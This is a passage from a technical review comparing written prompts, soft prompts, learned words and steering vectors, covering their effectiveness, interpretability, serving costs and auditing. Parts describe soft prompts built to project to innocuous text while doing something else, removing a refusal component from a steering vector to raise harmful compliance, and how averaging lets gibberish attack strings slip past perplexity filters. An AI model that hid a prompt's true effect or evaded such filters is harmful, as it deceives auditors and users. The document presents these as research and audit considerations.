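| Author's own abstract | 53.2 | 100% | – | 41.5 | 100% | – |

Adding examples to the prompt made the imitation worse for both groups. Steering improved it a little and kept most of the text's quality. The shared adapter imitated style best, but its abstracts were often repetitive, which the style scores alone would not have shown.

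The methods again used different data. Difference-of-means steering needed an outline of each example paper, from which the model could write a neutral abstract for contrast. Popp and colleagues therefore treat this steering method as a reference point rather than a competing method. The last three methods were first trained on examples from many other authors. The editor has only her own 100 pairs, so the fairest comparison for her is between pasted examples and difference-of-means steering.

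Steering's advantage over the outline alone is also small, about seven abstracts out of 203 for known authors and 11 out of 328 for new ones. The classifier partly recognizes authors by topic, which is why it did far better than chance on abstracts written from the outline alone. Popp and colleagues didn't test whether the learned methods captured an individual author's style or just made the text more like human writing in general.

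The difference-of-means vectors and the predicted vectors imitated style about equally well, even though they pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with average cosine similarities between −0.03 and −0.05. If the same is true of the editor's quality, a prompt could succeed without reproducing the direction of her vector.

### Soft prompts against steering

Neither of these studies of personal writing tested an optimized prompt. Radevski and colleagues compared trained input vectors with steering, but on named constraints such as language, length and capitalization. They trained one vector for each constraint and another to join them, then asked Qwen3 8B to satisfy two constraints at once. On pairs not used to train the joining vector, the model succeeded 76.9 percent of the time with trained input vectors, 71.8 percent with written instructions and 0.5 percent with steering vectors.

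This result probably understates what steering can do for a single trait. The steered outputs were broken, scoring 1.1 out of 5 for quality compared with 4.9 for the other two methods. Radevski and colleagues note that combining separately made edits to a model is known to be destructive. Exact word counts and letter case are also very different from a manner of answering.

Steering did better than input changes in image generation. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) tries to reproduce the improvement that reinforcement learning gives image generators without changing the original model's weights. A fitted prompt token recovered 7 to 32 percent of the improvement on three test sets. A fixed prompt suffix gained less than 30 percent of what fitted steering vectors gained.

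The same experiments show that the choice of steering method can determine the result of a comparison. On a test of rendering text in images, removing the component along the difference of means from the fitted vectors left 96 percent of their gain. A comparison that uses only the difference of means could therefore understate how well steering works. Similarly, a comparison that tests only a single prompt token could understate how well soft prompts work.

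### Results and missing comparisons

The table lists the main comparisons and the ones that would directly answer the editor's question. "Not run" means nobody has published the comparison.

| Methods compared | Target type | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt and steering (AxBench) | Described concepts | Description for the prompt, 72 examples for trained steering | Prompt far ahead of difference of means; some later methods beat it |
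| Searched text and steering (Saini and colleagues) | Named tendencies, fixed answers | Labeled examples | RESGA and SAEGA each better in 8 of 9 cases, with unequal tuning |
| Searched text and steering (Akar) | Answering in German | Contrasting German and English pairs | 26 and 27 successes out of 30 on Gemma 2 2B |
| Trained input vectors and steering (Radevski and colleagues) | Two named constraints at once | 50,000 prompts per constraint for the input vectors | 76.9% and 0.5% |
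| Pasted examples and steering (Chen and colleagues) | Personal style | Five texts for the prompt, more for some steering vectors | Steering rated higher on all four tasks |
| Pasted examples and steering (Popp and colleagues) | Author style | Three abstracts, plus their papers' outlines for steering | −13% and 16% of the gap for known authors; −25% and 18% for new ones |
| About 100 pasted pairs and steering | No adequate description | Same pairs for both | Not run |
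| Instruction written by a search and steering | No adequate description | Same pairs for both | Not run |
| Token string found with gradients and steering | No adequate description | Same pairs for both | Not run |
| Soft prompt or learned word and steering | No adequate description | Same pairs for both | Not run |

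## Finding out what an unreadable prompt does

People can check an ordinary prompt by reading it, which is how Lumer and colleagues spotted the memorized questions in theirs. The editor can't do this with a soft prompt or a string of gibberish. Without another way to find out what the prompt does, she might grade its answers highly and never learn that it also makes the model less willing to admit ignorance.

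### Rounding to the nearest tokens

The obvious way to read a soft prompt is nearest-token projection, which replaces each vector with the vocabulary token whose embedding is most similar to it. Patel and colleagues want the resulting text to be faithful, meaning that it affects the model as the original vectors do, and scrutable, meaning that a person can understand it. They report that ordinary soft prompts fail both tests, because the projected text is gibberish and loses all of the soft prompt's improvement. Akar's soft suffixes failed in the same way. Patel and colleagues suggest that token embeddings lie so far apart that projection moves each vector a long way, and that the model never encountered the space between them in training.

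Projection can also give fluent text that has nothing to do with the prompt's effect. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts to perform a task while staying close to an unrelated text. They minimized

task loss + γ × average squared distance from the text's embeddings,

with γ = 0.01. The model was GPT-2 Large. They used 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection. Every soft prompt started at the embeddings of its text. For comparison, they trained prompts from the same starting points with γ = 0, so that the vectors could move freely. The table gives averages in percent, with the last column measuring how many words the projection shared with the chosen text.

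| Task | Accuracy, free | Accuracy, tied to unrelated text | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five ratings | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

One prompt sorted news stories with 89.2 percent accuracy, although it projected exactly to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another projected to a line of computer code and rated films as well as most other prompts. Accuracy fell by about 1.5 percent whether the vectors were tied to a true description of the task or to irrelevant text. The overlap between the projection and the chosen text stayed below 60 percent with four tokens but was nearly perfect with 14 or more. Larger models lost less accuracy when their prompts were tied to a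 text. On two-class film reviews, the smallest GPT-2 lost 1.2 percent of its accuracy and the largest lost 0.2 percent.

This is possible because each token has a region of vectors that project to it. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and similarity is the dot product. Every vector whose first number is larger than its second projects to a, including (0.6, 0.5) and (50, −30). The layers above can produce very different outputs for those two vectors.

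Khashabi and colleagues built these prompts to mislead, so the result doesn't show that a soft prompt trained in the usual way will project to a false description. Even their projections contained some information about the task. In a prompt for rating films, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and "terrible" is one of the ratings. But if the editor starts a soft prompt from her best written instruction, the trained vectors may still round to that instruction, in which case the projection wouldn't show what training had added. Khashabi and colleagues also warn of deliberate concealment, such as a prompt for ranking job applicants that projects to a harmless description but disadvantages a minority group.

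### Translating a soft prompt into words

More recent methods use the internal vectors the model computes when it processes a soft prompt. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, ran a model on a soft prompt and copied the internal vectors from one layer into placeholder positions in a second prompt. The second prompt listed descriptions of other tasks, so the model continued with a description of this one. Their method, InSPEcT, often named the task correctly, and did so more often when the soft prompt performed the task well.

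Asking a model to list the features it uses can also expose shortcuts that a soft prompt learned in training. Ramati and colleagues trained soft prompts to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a dataset with known shortcuts. The word "outside", for example, tends to appear where the answer is yes. When the model's list included a shortcut word, the model tended to give the associated answer too often, but there was no such bias on average when the list included none.

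InSPEcT depends heavily on which layers it copies from and to, and most of the 1,024 combinations in an 8-billion-parameter Llama produce nonsense. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) instead trained a copy of the model to translate soft prompts into text, using soft prompts for 539 tasks paired with written instructions. When they used its translations as prompts for new tasks, the outputs scored 0.22 for overlap with the correct ones, which is 32 percent of the soft prompts' score of about 0.70. InSPEcT's descriptions reached 13 percent. Both percentages are ratios of raw scores and don't subtract what a generic prompt would score.

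Poor translation explains only part of the shortfall. The original human instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, so most of what the soft prompts contributed was missing from the task descriptions. Kongsomjit and colleagues point out that their translator learned to state what a task is but never how to solve it. Even a perfect translation of the editor's soft prompt might be "Answer the library user's question", which is accurate but doesn't help. The translator's mistakes are also hard to spot because they are in fluent English. For example, it described a soft prompt for rating films as one for sorting messages into invitations, retweets and general information.

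### Asking the model what a learned word means

A learned word can be used in an ordinary sentence, so people can ask the model about it. Hewitt and colleagues call the model's answer a self-verbalization. They gave Gemma 3 4B twelve requests about each of their seven words, asking for synonyms, the tone of the answers the word produces, or an instruction that would produce such answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash then condensed the replies about each word into one instruction, using Gemma's replies to similar questions without the word as a comparison.

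A model can invent a plausible meaning for a word, so Hewitt and colleagues tested each description with what they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the word in the prompt with the description and measured how much of the gap it closed. They did the same with single synonyms.

| Concept | First synonym | Best synonym | Long description | Learned word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | −1% | 24% | 39% | 36% |
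| Short | 36% | 58% | 110% | 105% |
| Single sentence | 86% | 86% | 98% | 98% |
| Frequent "like" | 2% | 5% | 32% | 103% |
| Flattery | 17% | 33% | 100% | 103% |
| Refusal | 23% | 44% | 76% | 95% |
| Wrong answer | 13% | 24% | 127% | 103% |
| Average | 25% | 39% | 83% | 92% |

Capping every score at 100 percent lowers the averages to 90 percent for the words and 78 percent for the long descriptions.

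In the failure on "like", Gemini's summary specified a "solitary, introspective" tone and mentioned "like" only as one of several fillers. Gemma's synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Training for that word had started from the embedding of "single", so Gemma seems to have described the starting point more than the behavior. The word for short answers started from "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The editor could train her word twice from unrelated starting words and distrust anything that appears in only one of the two descriptions.

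A high score can also mislead, because it shows only that the description matches the word on whatever the grader measures. The description for wrong answers closed 127 percent of the gap, but it is an instruction to produce random strings of characters, misspellings and refusals to engage. The exemplars came from an instruction to give factually wrong or otherwise flawed answers. The judge scored only how wrong the answers were, so its scores didn't distinguish these behaviors.

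It is also unclear how much of this is self-knowledge. Every request included the phrase that triggers the behavior, so Gemma's replies showed the behavior as well as describing it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini noticed the frequent "like" in the replies. If so, in the editor's case Gemini would have to find words for a quality it can see in examples, which was her original problem. Their seven concepts all had short descriptions from the start, so 83 percent is probably optimistic for her. The test would still measure how much a description leaves out. If her learned word closed 90 percent of the gap and the best description closed 30 percent, the description would miss most of the word's effect.

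Park and colleagues trained a word to stand for children's answers, and Mistral 7B gave sensible synonyms for it, such as "childlike" and "simple". But the model also described those answers with invented words, including "poornessily", which it explained as making things simple and easy to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that it was trying to produce the trained word, which had appeared only in questions. Africa and Holmes fill this gap by also training the word as an answer.

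### Machine-only synonyms

Some of the synonyms a model generates make no sense to people but still change its answers as intended. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers. Its reply falsely described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" as a synonym. Adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65 percent of the gap to a single sentence. With this instruction, its answer to a request for a tiramisu recipe named a few ingredients and ended with "Repeat."

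The word "lack" also worked on a different model, cutting Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Asking for a "record" answer, another of Gemma's suggestions, left the average at 42.8 sentences, so an odd adjective isn't enough by itself to shorten answers. Hewitt and colleagues call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms. A person might connect "lack" with missing content in hindsight, but few people would choose it to ask for brevity.

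The editor could use this to replace a learned word with text. She could collect dozens of the model's synonyms for her word, test each one, and give the best to users who can only enter text. Her chances of success look modest, since the best synonym closed 39 percent of the gap on average across the seven concepts. She would also be sharing a prompt whose effect nobody could guess from reading it.

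### Studying which answers change

Researchers can also study the vectors' effects without interpreting the vectors themselves. Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, did this with soft prompts trained to reverse a model's correct judgments about short logical arguments. One task was to decide whether a conclusion follows from two premises. The dataset had 256 argument forms, each in four wordings, and the test forms did not appear in training. Chen measured the flip rate (the share of targeted correct answers that changed to the wrong answer) and the damage (the share of other correct answers that became wrong).

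On Qwen3.6, prompts meant to turn "valid" into "invalid" flipped 72 to 90 percent of the targeted answers and damaged at most 0.1 percent of the others. These rates don't show that the prompts changed only how the model handles valid arguments. Only 24 of the 256 forms are valid, and a model that answered "invalid" to all 256 would flip every targeted answer and damage none of the others.

Chen therefore compared the prompts with simpler interventions. The prompts' main effect was a broad preference for one answer. Adding a fixed bonus to the score for "invalid", with no soft prompt, flipped 78 percent of the targeted answers and also did no damage. Randomly switching which letter stood for which answer didn't remove the prompts' effect, so they favored a meaning rather than a letter. Random vectors of the same size had far less effect. On Gemma 4 31B, they flipped under 1 percent of valid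 judgments in new wordings, while the trained prompts flipped 56 percent. Neutral readable phrases changed no answers on the unseen examples. Prompts trained on this task had little effect on a second task, judging whether statements could all be true together.

Models with equal flip rates can behave differently. A simple formula based on the correct answer and the model's original scores explained 82 to 87 percent of the variation in Gemma's final scores, but only 20 to 41 percent in Qwen3-8B's. However, each test set had only six targeted forms, and the flip rates varied considerably depending on how Chen split the data.

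The editor's answers are paragraphs, so she can't check whether a single judgment flips, but she can use the same controls. She could collect answers to 200 varied questions with and without her soft prompt and note which ones change and how. She could then repeat this with a random soft prompt and with a plain instruction such as "Use short sentences." If the plain instruction changes the same answers in the same way, her soft prompt works mostly as an instruction to use short sentences.

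### Whether a steering vector is any clearer

A steering vector is also a list of numbers that nobody can read, and it may contain several concepts. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-of-means vector between medical research answers and general ones. They used it to steer Qwen 2.5 7B on 128 everyday requests, and a judge model named the main thing steering had added to each answer. The additions ranged from immune signaling to the fuel consumption of heavy traffic.

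They then split the vector into parts by matching each medical activation with the most similar general one and training a sparse autoencoder with 16 features on the differences. They steered with one feature at a time to see what each did. At one layer, four features passed their checks: cell-signaling terms, treatments, research findings and diseases. Each feature's effects were more consistent across requests than the original vector's, with an average similarity of 0.33 compared with 0.21.

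The parts can work against one another. A vector for unsafe answers turned out to include a component for refusing requests. Removing it raised a score for harmful compliance from 0.057 to 0.352 at one layer of Qwen, though the other three settings changed much less. The calculation is

new vector = v − (v·r) r,

where r is the unwanted direction, scaled to length 1.

Two things limit what the editor could learn this way. Hiramatsu and colleagues used 8,192 answers on each side, and they discarded features without a clear description. They note that some candidate features may capture subtle shifts in style or tone, and the quality she wants could easily be one of those.

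People can also ask questions about a vector, much as they do about a learned word. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a model trained to answer plain-language questions about activation vectors, including differences between them. The vectors enter at placeholder positions in the question. The editor could then test the answer with plug-in evaluation.

An unreadable prompt lacks much of prompting's usual advantage, and a soft prompt may be harder to study than a steering vector. Steering adds the same vector everywhere, and the editor can halve it, reverse it or remove a component. The 20 vectors of a soft prompt act together through attention, so examining them one by one could be misleading. When Chen shuffled their order, most of the effect disappeared in Gemma, though much of it survived in Qwen3-8B.

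A gibberish hard prompt is easier to investigate than a soft prompt because anyone can delete or replace a token and look at the new answers, without white-box access. Sometimes a shortcut is visible in the text, like the letter B in Saini and colleagues' prompts for multiple-choice questions. But the most influential token is often a punctuation mark, so editing can show which tokens matter without explaining why.

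A vector has a different advantage, because the editor can compare it with directions she already understands. Suppose v = (0.5, −0.2) and a direction for brevity, computed from short and long answers, is r = (0.8, −0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.52/0.54 ≈ 0.97. Removing the brevity component leaves (0.08, 0.11), about a quarter of the original length, so v mostly represents brevity. A low similarity would be less informative, since Popp and colleagues found nearly unrelated vectors that produced equally good imitations of style. With white-box access, she can also average the change a prompt causes in the activations and compare that average with the same directions.

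### Tests for side effects

A test can reveal a side effect only if some of its questions can trigger it. Suppose every question in the editor's collection had a known answer. A prompt or vector fitted to those pairs might make the model make up answers to questions it can't answer, and she wouldn't see this by testing on her 20 untouched pairs. To detect it, she would have to add questions that nobody can answer.

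*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) describes a systematic version of such a test. A judge scores the model's answers on 67 behaviors for each steering direction, producing a matrix of which behaviors each direction strengthens or weakens. The same scoring would work for prompts. The editor would need to repeat it for every candidate, because *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that two methods with the same target can have different side effects. Of two methods that targeted one kind of hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B, one also reduced a second kind and the other made it worse.

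Once she knows about a side effect, the next step is to find its source, and this depends on the method.

| Method | Test | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt | Delete or replace each token, then regrade the quality and the side effect separately | A token that causes the side effect and adds nothing to the quality |
| Soft prompt | Compare its changes with those from random vectors and from plain instructions | General disturbance, or a simple habit such as brevity |
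| Learned word | Put each part of the model's description in the word's place | An unwanted trait that came with the wanted one |
| Steering vector | Vary the strength, then remove known directions one at a time | A separate component that causes the side effect |

Detecting a rare side effect takes many test questions. If a prompt causes bluffing on 1 percent of suitable questions, a test with 100 of them has a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of showing no bluffing. With 300 questions, the chance falls to 5 percent.

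## Access, running costs and auditing in deployment

The editor may find a method that works in her experiments but that the library's users can't run, because fitting a method and running it can require different kinds of access.

| Method | Access needed to fit it | Access needed to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Many-shot prompt | None | Text input |
| Searched instruction | Text input and output, plus token probabilities for some scores | Text input |
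| Gradient-found text | White-box access to gradients | Text input |
| Soft prompt or learned word | White-box access to gradients | A server that accepts vectors as input |
| Steering vector | White-box access to activations, plus gradients for trained vectors | A server that edits activations while the model answers |

A text prompt found with gradients needs white-box access only during the search. If the target model is closed, the editor has to search on an open model and test whether the prompt transfers. Transfer rates in Akar's German experiments ranged from 5 to 100 percent. The prompt may also tokenize differently once it is pasted as text. For example, if the search puts the tokens "pat" and "ient" side by side, the tokenizer may read them as the single token "patient". The editor should therefore score the prompt after converting it to text and back to tokens.

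Running a soft prompt requires less access to the model than training one. The editor could train one on her own copy of an open model and send the vectors to another company's copy. The operator of a server could also add a learned word to the tokenizer and its vector to the embedding table, so users could type the word. Steering requires more access because, as Akar notes, it changes the model's internal states at every generation step.

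### What serving software accepts

vLLM and SGLang are open-source programs that many organizations use to serve language models. According to vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, the server accepts soft prompts if its operator turns on an option at launch. A chat request can place vectors between pieces of text, which allows a learned word in the middle of a sentence. SGLang accepts vectors in place of text, so the user's software has to look up the embeddings of the question as well. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* documents the same kind of input for its inference server, and AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* does so for vLLM on Amazon's own chips.

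A hosted service may refuse vectors even if it runs this software. vLLM warns that vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server and advises operators to accept them only from trusted users, so a public service has good reason to leave the option off.

Editing activations usually requires an add-on. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *vLLM Hook v1* that vLLM alone doesn't let operators change a model's internal states. Their plug-in adds steering. Operators set the method, strength, layers and vector in a configuration file, and individual requests can override these settings. Alan Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, a plug-in published from a UK government account, can apply different vectors to requests in the same batch. SGLang can attach an operator's own functions to chosen parts of the model at launch.

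SGLang and vLLM have built-in support for adapters, such as those trained with LoRA. Users can name an adapter in each SGLang request, and Red Hat's *vLLM server usage* lists an option for loading adapters into vLLM. A text-only interface to a closed model doesn't accept adapters.

### Memory and work per token

*On representation steering* shows that a prompt's memory use and the computation it adds to each answer token are proportional to its length. It concludes that instructions of 50 to 400 tokens add almost nothing to either when the whole context is thousands of tokens long. The editor's pasted pairs are 75 times as long as a 400-token instruction.

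In Llama 3.1 8B, each answer token takes about 8,192 multiplications per layer for every earlier position, or about 262,144 over all 32 layers. Half of these compare the token's queries with the stored keys, and half average the values. The next table applies this to the running example, at two bytes per stored number.

| Method | Memory per setting | Extra work per answer token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pasted pairs, 30,000 tokens | 3.9 GB | 7.9 billion multiplications |
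| Searched instruction, 50 tokens | 6.6 MB | 13 million multiplications |
| Token string or soft prompt, 20 positions | 2.6 MB | 5.2 million multiplications |
| Steering vector at one layer | 8 KB | 4,096 additions |

The rest of the model uses about 8 billion multiplications per token, roughly one for each weight. Pasting the pairs into the prompt therefore nearly doubles the arithmetic for each answer token, even when the server has cached the pairs. The soft prompt adds less than 0.1 percent.

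Steering adds almost no arithmetic, but it can still slow a server considerably. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured this in *EasySteer* on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using vectors of zeros, which take the same work to add but leave the answers unchanged. When the server handled many requests together, with answers of up to 2,048 tokens, steering one layer reduced the number of tokens per second by 4 percent, steering all 28 layers by 6 percent, and adding three vectors at every layer by 9 percent. With one request at a time, the same three setups reduced it by 14, 16 and 23 percent.

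Most of the delay comes from how the software inserts the edit. Fast servers record the sequence of operations on the graphics processor and replay it for each token. A tool that interrupts the recording forces the main processor to start each operation separately. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, compared tools that steer one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Among research tools, NNsight increased the average time between tokens by 154 percent and TransformerLens by 443 percent. OrigaMI, which builds the edit into the recording, increased it by 1.2 percent. A newer mode of EasySteer had similarly low overhead for simple vectors, but more complex edits reduced its throughput by up to 39 percent.

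### Different settings for different users

If every user needs the same 100 pairs in the same order, one cached copy can serve them all. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, OpenAI's and Anthropic's public services also cache prefixes. When memory runs short, a vLLM server discards the parts of its cache that have gone unused longest. If it discards the pairs, it has to process all 30,000 tokens again the next time a request uses them.

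Caches for 50 editors with different sets of pairs would take up 197 gigabytes, while 50 steering vectors would take up 0.4 megabytes. But steering can conflict with caching. Suppose two branches of the library send the same question, but only the first steers the prompt's tokens. Steering changes the keys and values in later layers, so reusing them would partly steer the second branch's answer too. vLLM checks the adapter's identity before reusing a cached prefix, but its listed examples of such checks don't include steering settings. Blum and colleagues say that OrigaMI can't yet apply different edits to requests that share a cached prefix.

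The editor's recipe adds v only after the prompt, so it leaves the first question's cache unchanged. In a conversation, however, the steered answer becomes part of the next prompt. An operator could keep the settings separate by giving each combination of vector and strength its own cache salt, an extra value in the request that restricts cache reuse to requests with the same value.

### Filters for improbable text

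A service might screen for strings to which a language model assigns low probability, because attacks on a model's safeguards can look like gibberish. SGLang can return the log probability of each prompt token, which such a filter needs.

The filter's result depends on how much text it averages. Suppose a 20-token gibberish string has an average cross-entropy of 10, and the 200 ordinary tokens around it average 3.7. The whole message averages

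(20 × 10 + 200 × 3.7) / 220 = 4.3,

which looks like ordinary text. A filter that averages every run of 20 tokens would find the value of 10. It would also raise false alarms on catalog numbers, unusual names and languages that the scoring model knows poorly.

A service may block a harmless prompt that worked for the editor the day before. A readable instruction avoids this risk. A soft prompt contains no text for the filter to examine, but an operator can detect one by comparing each input vector with the embedding table. Vectors from ordinary text match rows of the table exactly, while trained vectors almost never do. Anyone with the table can use the same comparison to recover the words from unaltered token embeddings, which weakens NVIDIA's suggestion that sending embeddings instead of text protects sensitive information.

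### Adjusting the strength

With Ko and colleagues' plug-in, users can set the steering strength in each request. A fixed prompt has no such setting, but the editor could prepare several text prompts and grade each one. For example, she could fit one suffix to activations steered at α = 1 and another at α = 2, as Akar did for German. Users could then choose between the two tested levels, but couldn't select one in between.

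Changing the number of pasted pairs gives rougher control. In the belief model, it changes how often the behavior appears, which may differ from how strongly it appears.

Multiplying a soft prompt's vectors by one half wouldn't reliably halve its effect. Llama normalizes each vector before the first attention layer, so the scaled vectors produce almost the same keys and values there. Later layers receive different inputs, but the effect on the answer is hard to predict.

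Ostermann and colleagues rate prompting, soft prompts, adapters and steering as reversible. Their definition covers both removing a change and adjusting it by degrees. All four are easy to remove, but only steering has a simple number for adjusting the change gradually.

Users can also weaken a text prompt by writing instructions that contradict it. *On representation steering* reports that RePS vectors trained to suppress a concept resisted attacks that defeated written prompts. Most library users have no reason to attack the prompt, so this advantage matters more to services that enforce rules.

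### Records for an auditor

An auditor needs to know exactly what the model received and what changed its activations. A text log is enough for the first three methods. SGLang has four levels of request logging, and the default level records only part of each input and output. The default level could omit a suffix at the end of a long prompt, so the operator should choose the level that records everything, subject to the library's privacy rules.

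| Method | What to save | How to compare versions | How to disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot prompt | All pairs, their order and layout | Compare the text, then grade answers | Remove the pairs |
| Searched instruction | The text, candidates, scores and models used | Compare the text, then grade answers | Remove the instruction |
| Gradient-found text | The text and its token numbers, the random seed and search settings | Replace tokens and grade answers | Remove the string |
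| Soft prompt | The vectors, a checksum and their position in the prompt | Grade answers | Omit the vectors |
| Steering vector | The vector, a checksum, layer, token positions and strength | Compare directions and lengths, then grade answers | Set the strength to zero |

A steered request and an ordinary one can contain identical text, so an auditor who sees only the conversation can't tell which answers the operator steered. The log must therefore record the vector's checksum and strength for every request.

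The operator also needs a quick way to turn off a faulty edit. Blum and colleagues found that restarting vLLM without the edit took 28 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B and 60 seconds for larger models such as Qwen3 32B, and interrupted every request in progress. OrigaMI can disable an edit in microseconds while the server keeps running. Without steering, OrigaMI's answers matched ordinary vLLM's token for token.

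To reproduce an answer, an auditor needs the same model and the same calculations. SGLang has options to select a model version, verify the model's files with a checksum and make inference deterministic. With a closed service, the auditor can save the text and the stated model version but can't verify the weights. She can, however, repeat the request and check whether the answers still meet her standard.

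An auditor needs more to reproduce the fit than to reproduce an answer. Refitting a difference-of-means vector requires the 200 texts, the model, the layer and the token position. Repeating a language-model search also requires the model that proposed the candidates, which its provider may have withdrawn by the time of the audit. The editor should therefore save every candidate and its score, not just the candidate selected.

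### When the model changes

The 100 saved pairs remain useful after a model update, but anything fitted to the old model may not. She can reuse the pasted pairs and the written instruction with the new model without refitting them, but she has to grade the answers again. She should also retest any text found by gradient search and expect to repeat that search more often, because many such strings transfer poorly.

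A soft prompt trained on one model may not run on another, because its vectors must have the same width as the new model's embeddings. Even if the widths match, the vectors may affect the new model differently. In either case, training has to start again. Anyone moving the prompt also has to check the formatting around the vectors. vLLM's chat interface adds the model's formatting markers automatically, but its plain completion interface requires the user to supply them as embeddings.

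A new steering vector takes 200 passes, but she first has to collect new contrasting answers, because the old ones show how the previous model usually answered. She then has to choose the layer and strength again. If training changed the old model only slightly, the old vector may still work, and grading it first could save this effort.

Changes to the serving software can also break an edit. Ko and colleagues changed how their plug-in attaches to vLLM between versions 0 and 1. An operator who depends on a plug-in should test it before upgrading the server and keep a written instruction as a fallback.

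### A team with only a text interface

Suppose the library answers 1,000 questions a day using a closed model that it can reach only by sending text. In the earlier examples, the pasted pairs averaged 7.0 on the editor's scale and the searched instruction averaged 5.0. Suppose the editor also tries the instruction with ten varied pairs, and this combination averages 6.2.

| Prompt | Prompt tokens per day | Share of the gap closed |
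|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs | 30 million | 83% |
| Instruction | 50,000 | 50% |
| Instruction and ten pairs | 3.05 million | 70% |

The combined prompt uses about a tenth as many tokens as the full set. Its lower score may be partly due to chance. If individual grades have a standard deviation of 2, an average over 20 questions has a standard error of 0.45, so a difference of 0.8 is inconclusive. She can recognize the quality without a saved answer to each question, so she can grade answers to 100 new questions and reduce the standard error to 0.2.

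If the difference disappears, the team should use the combined prompt. If it remains, the team should check what the provider charges for cached tokens, then decide whether the better answers are worth the extra tokens. A gradient-found string from an open model is worth testing only as another candidate, because the team would have trouble explaining it to colleagues, and an update or a filter could stop it from working. Whatever the team chooses, it should regularly rerun the same set of questions and grade the new answers, since a provider can change a closed model.

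### A team serving open weights

A team that runs Llama 3.1 8B itself can test every method. Suppose editors at ten branches each have 100 pairs that show a different quality. Pasting the pairs into prompts would require 39 gigabytes of cache in addition to 16 gigabytes for the model's weights, leaving at most 25 gigabytes for users' conversations on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Ten steering vectors would take up 80 kilobytes.

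The team should still grade the pasted pairs as a baseline. It can then compute a steering vector for each branch, test six combinations of layer and strength, and train a soft prompt on the same pairs. The final comparison should include ordinary tasks, such as calculating a due date, because Bao and colleagues found that steering every token nearly destroyed the model's ability to do arithmetic.

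If steering scores as well as the soft prompt and passes these tests, it is the better choice for this team because each branch can adjust the steering strength and the operator can disable one vector without affecting the others. The team should use a plug-in designed for serving and measure its speed under the library's normal load. If steering damages the answers, the team can use a soft prompt, which does not directly edit their activations and needs only the input option already in vLLM. If both score well below the pasted pairs, a branch with few users could keep its pairs in the prompt and accept slower answers.
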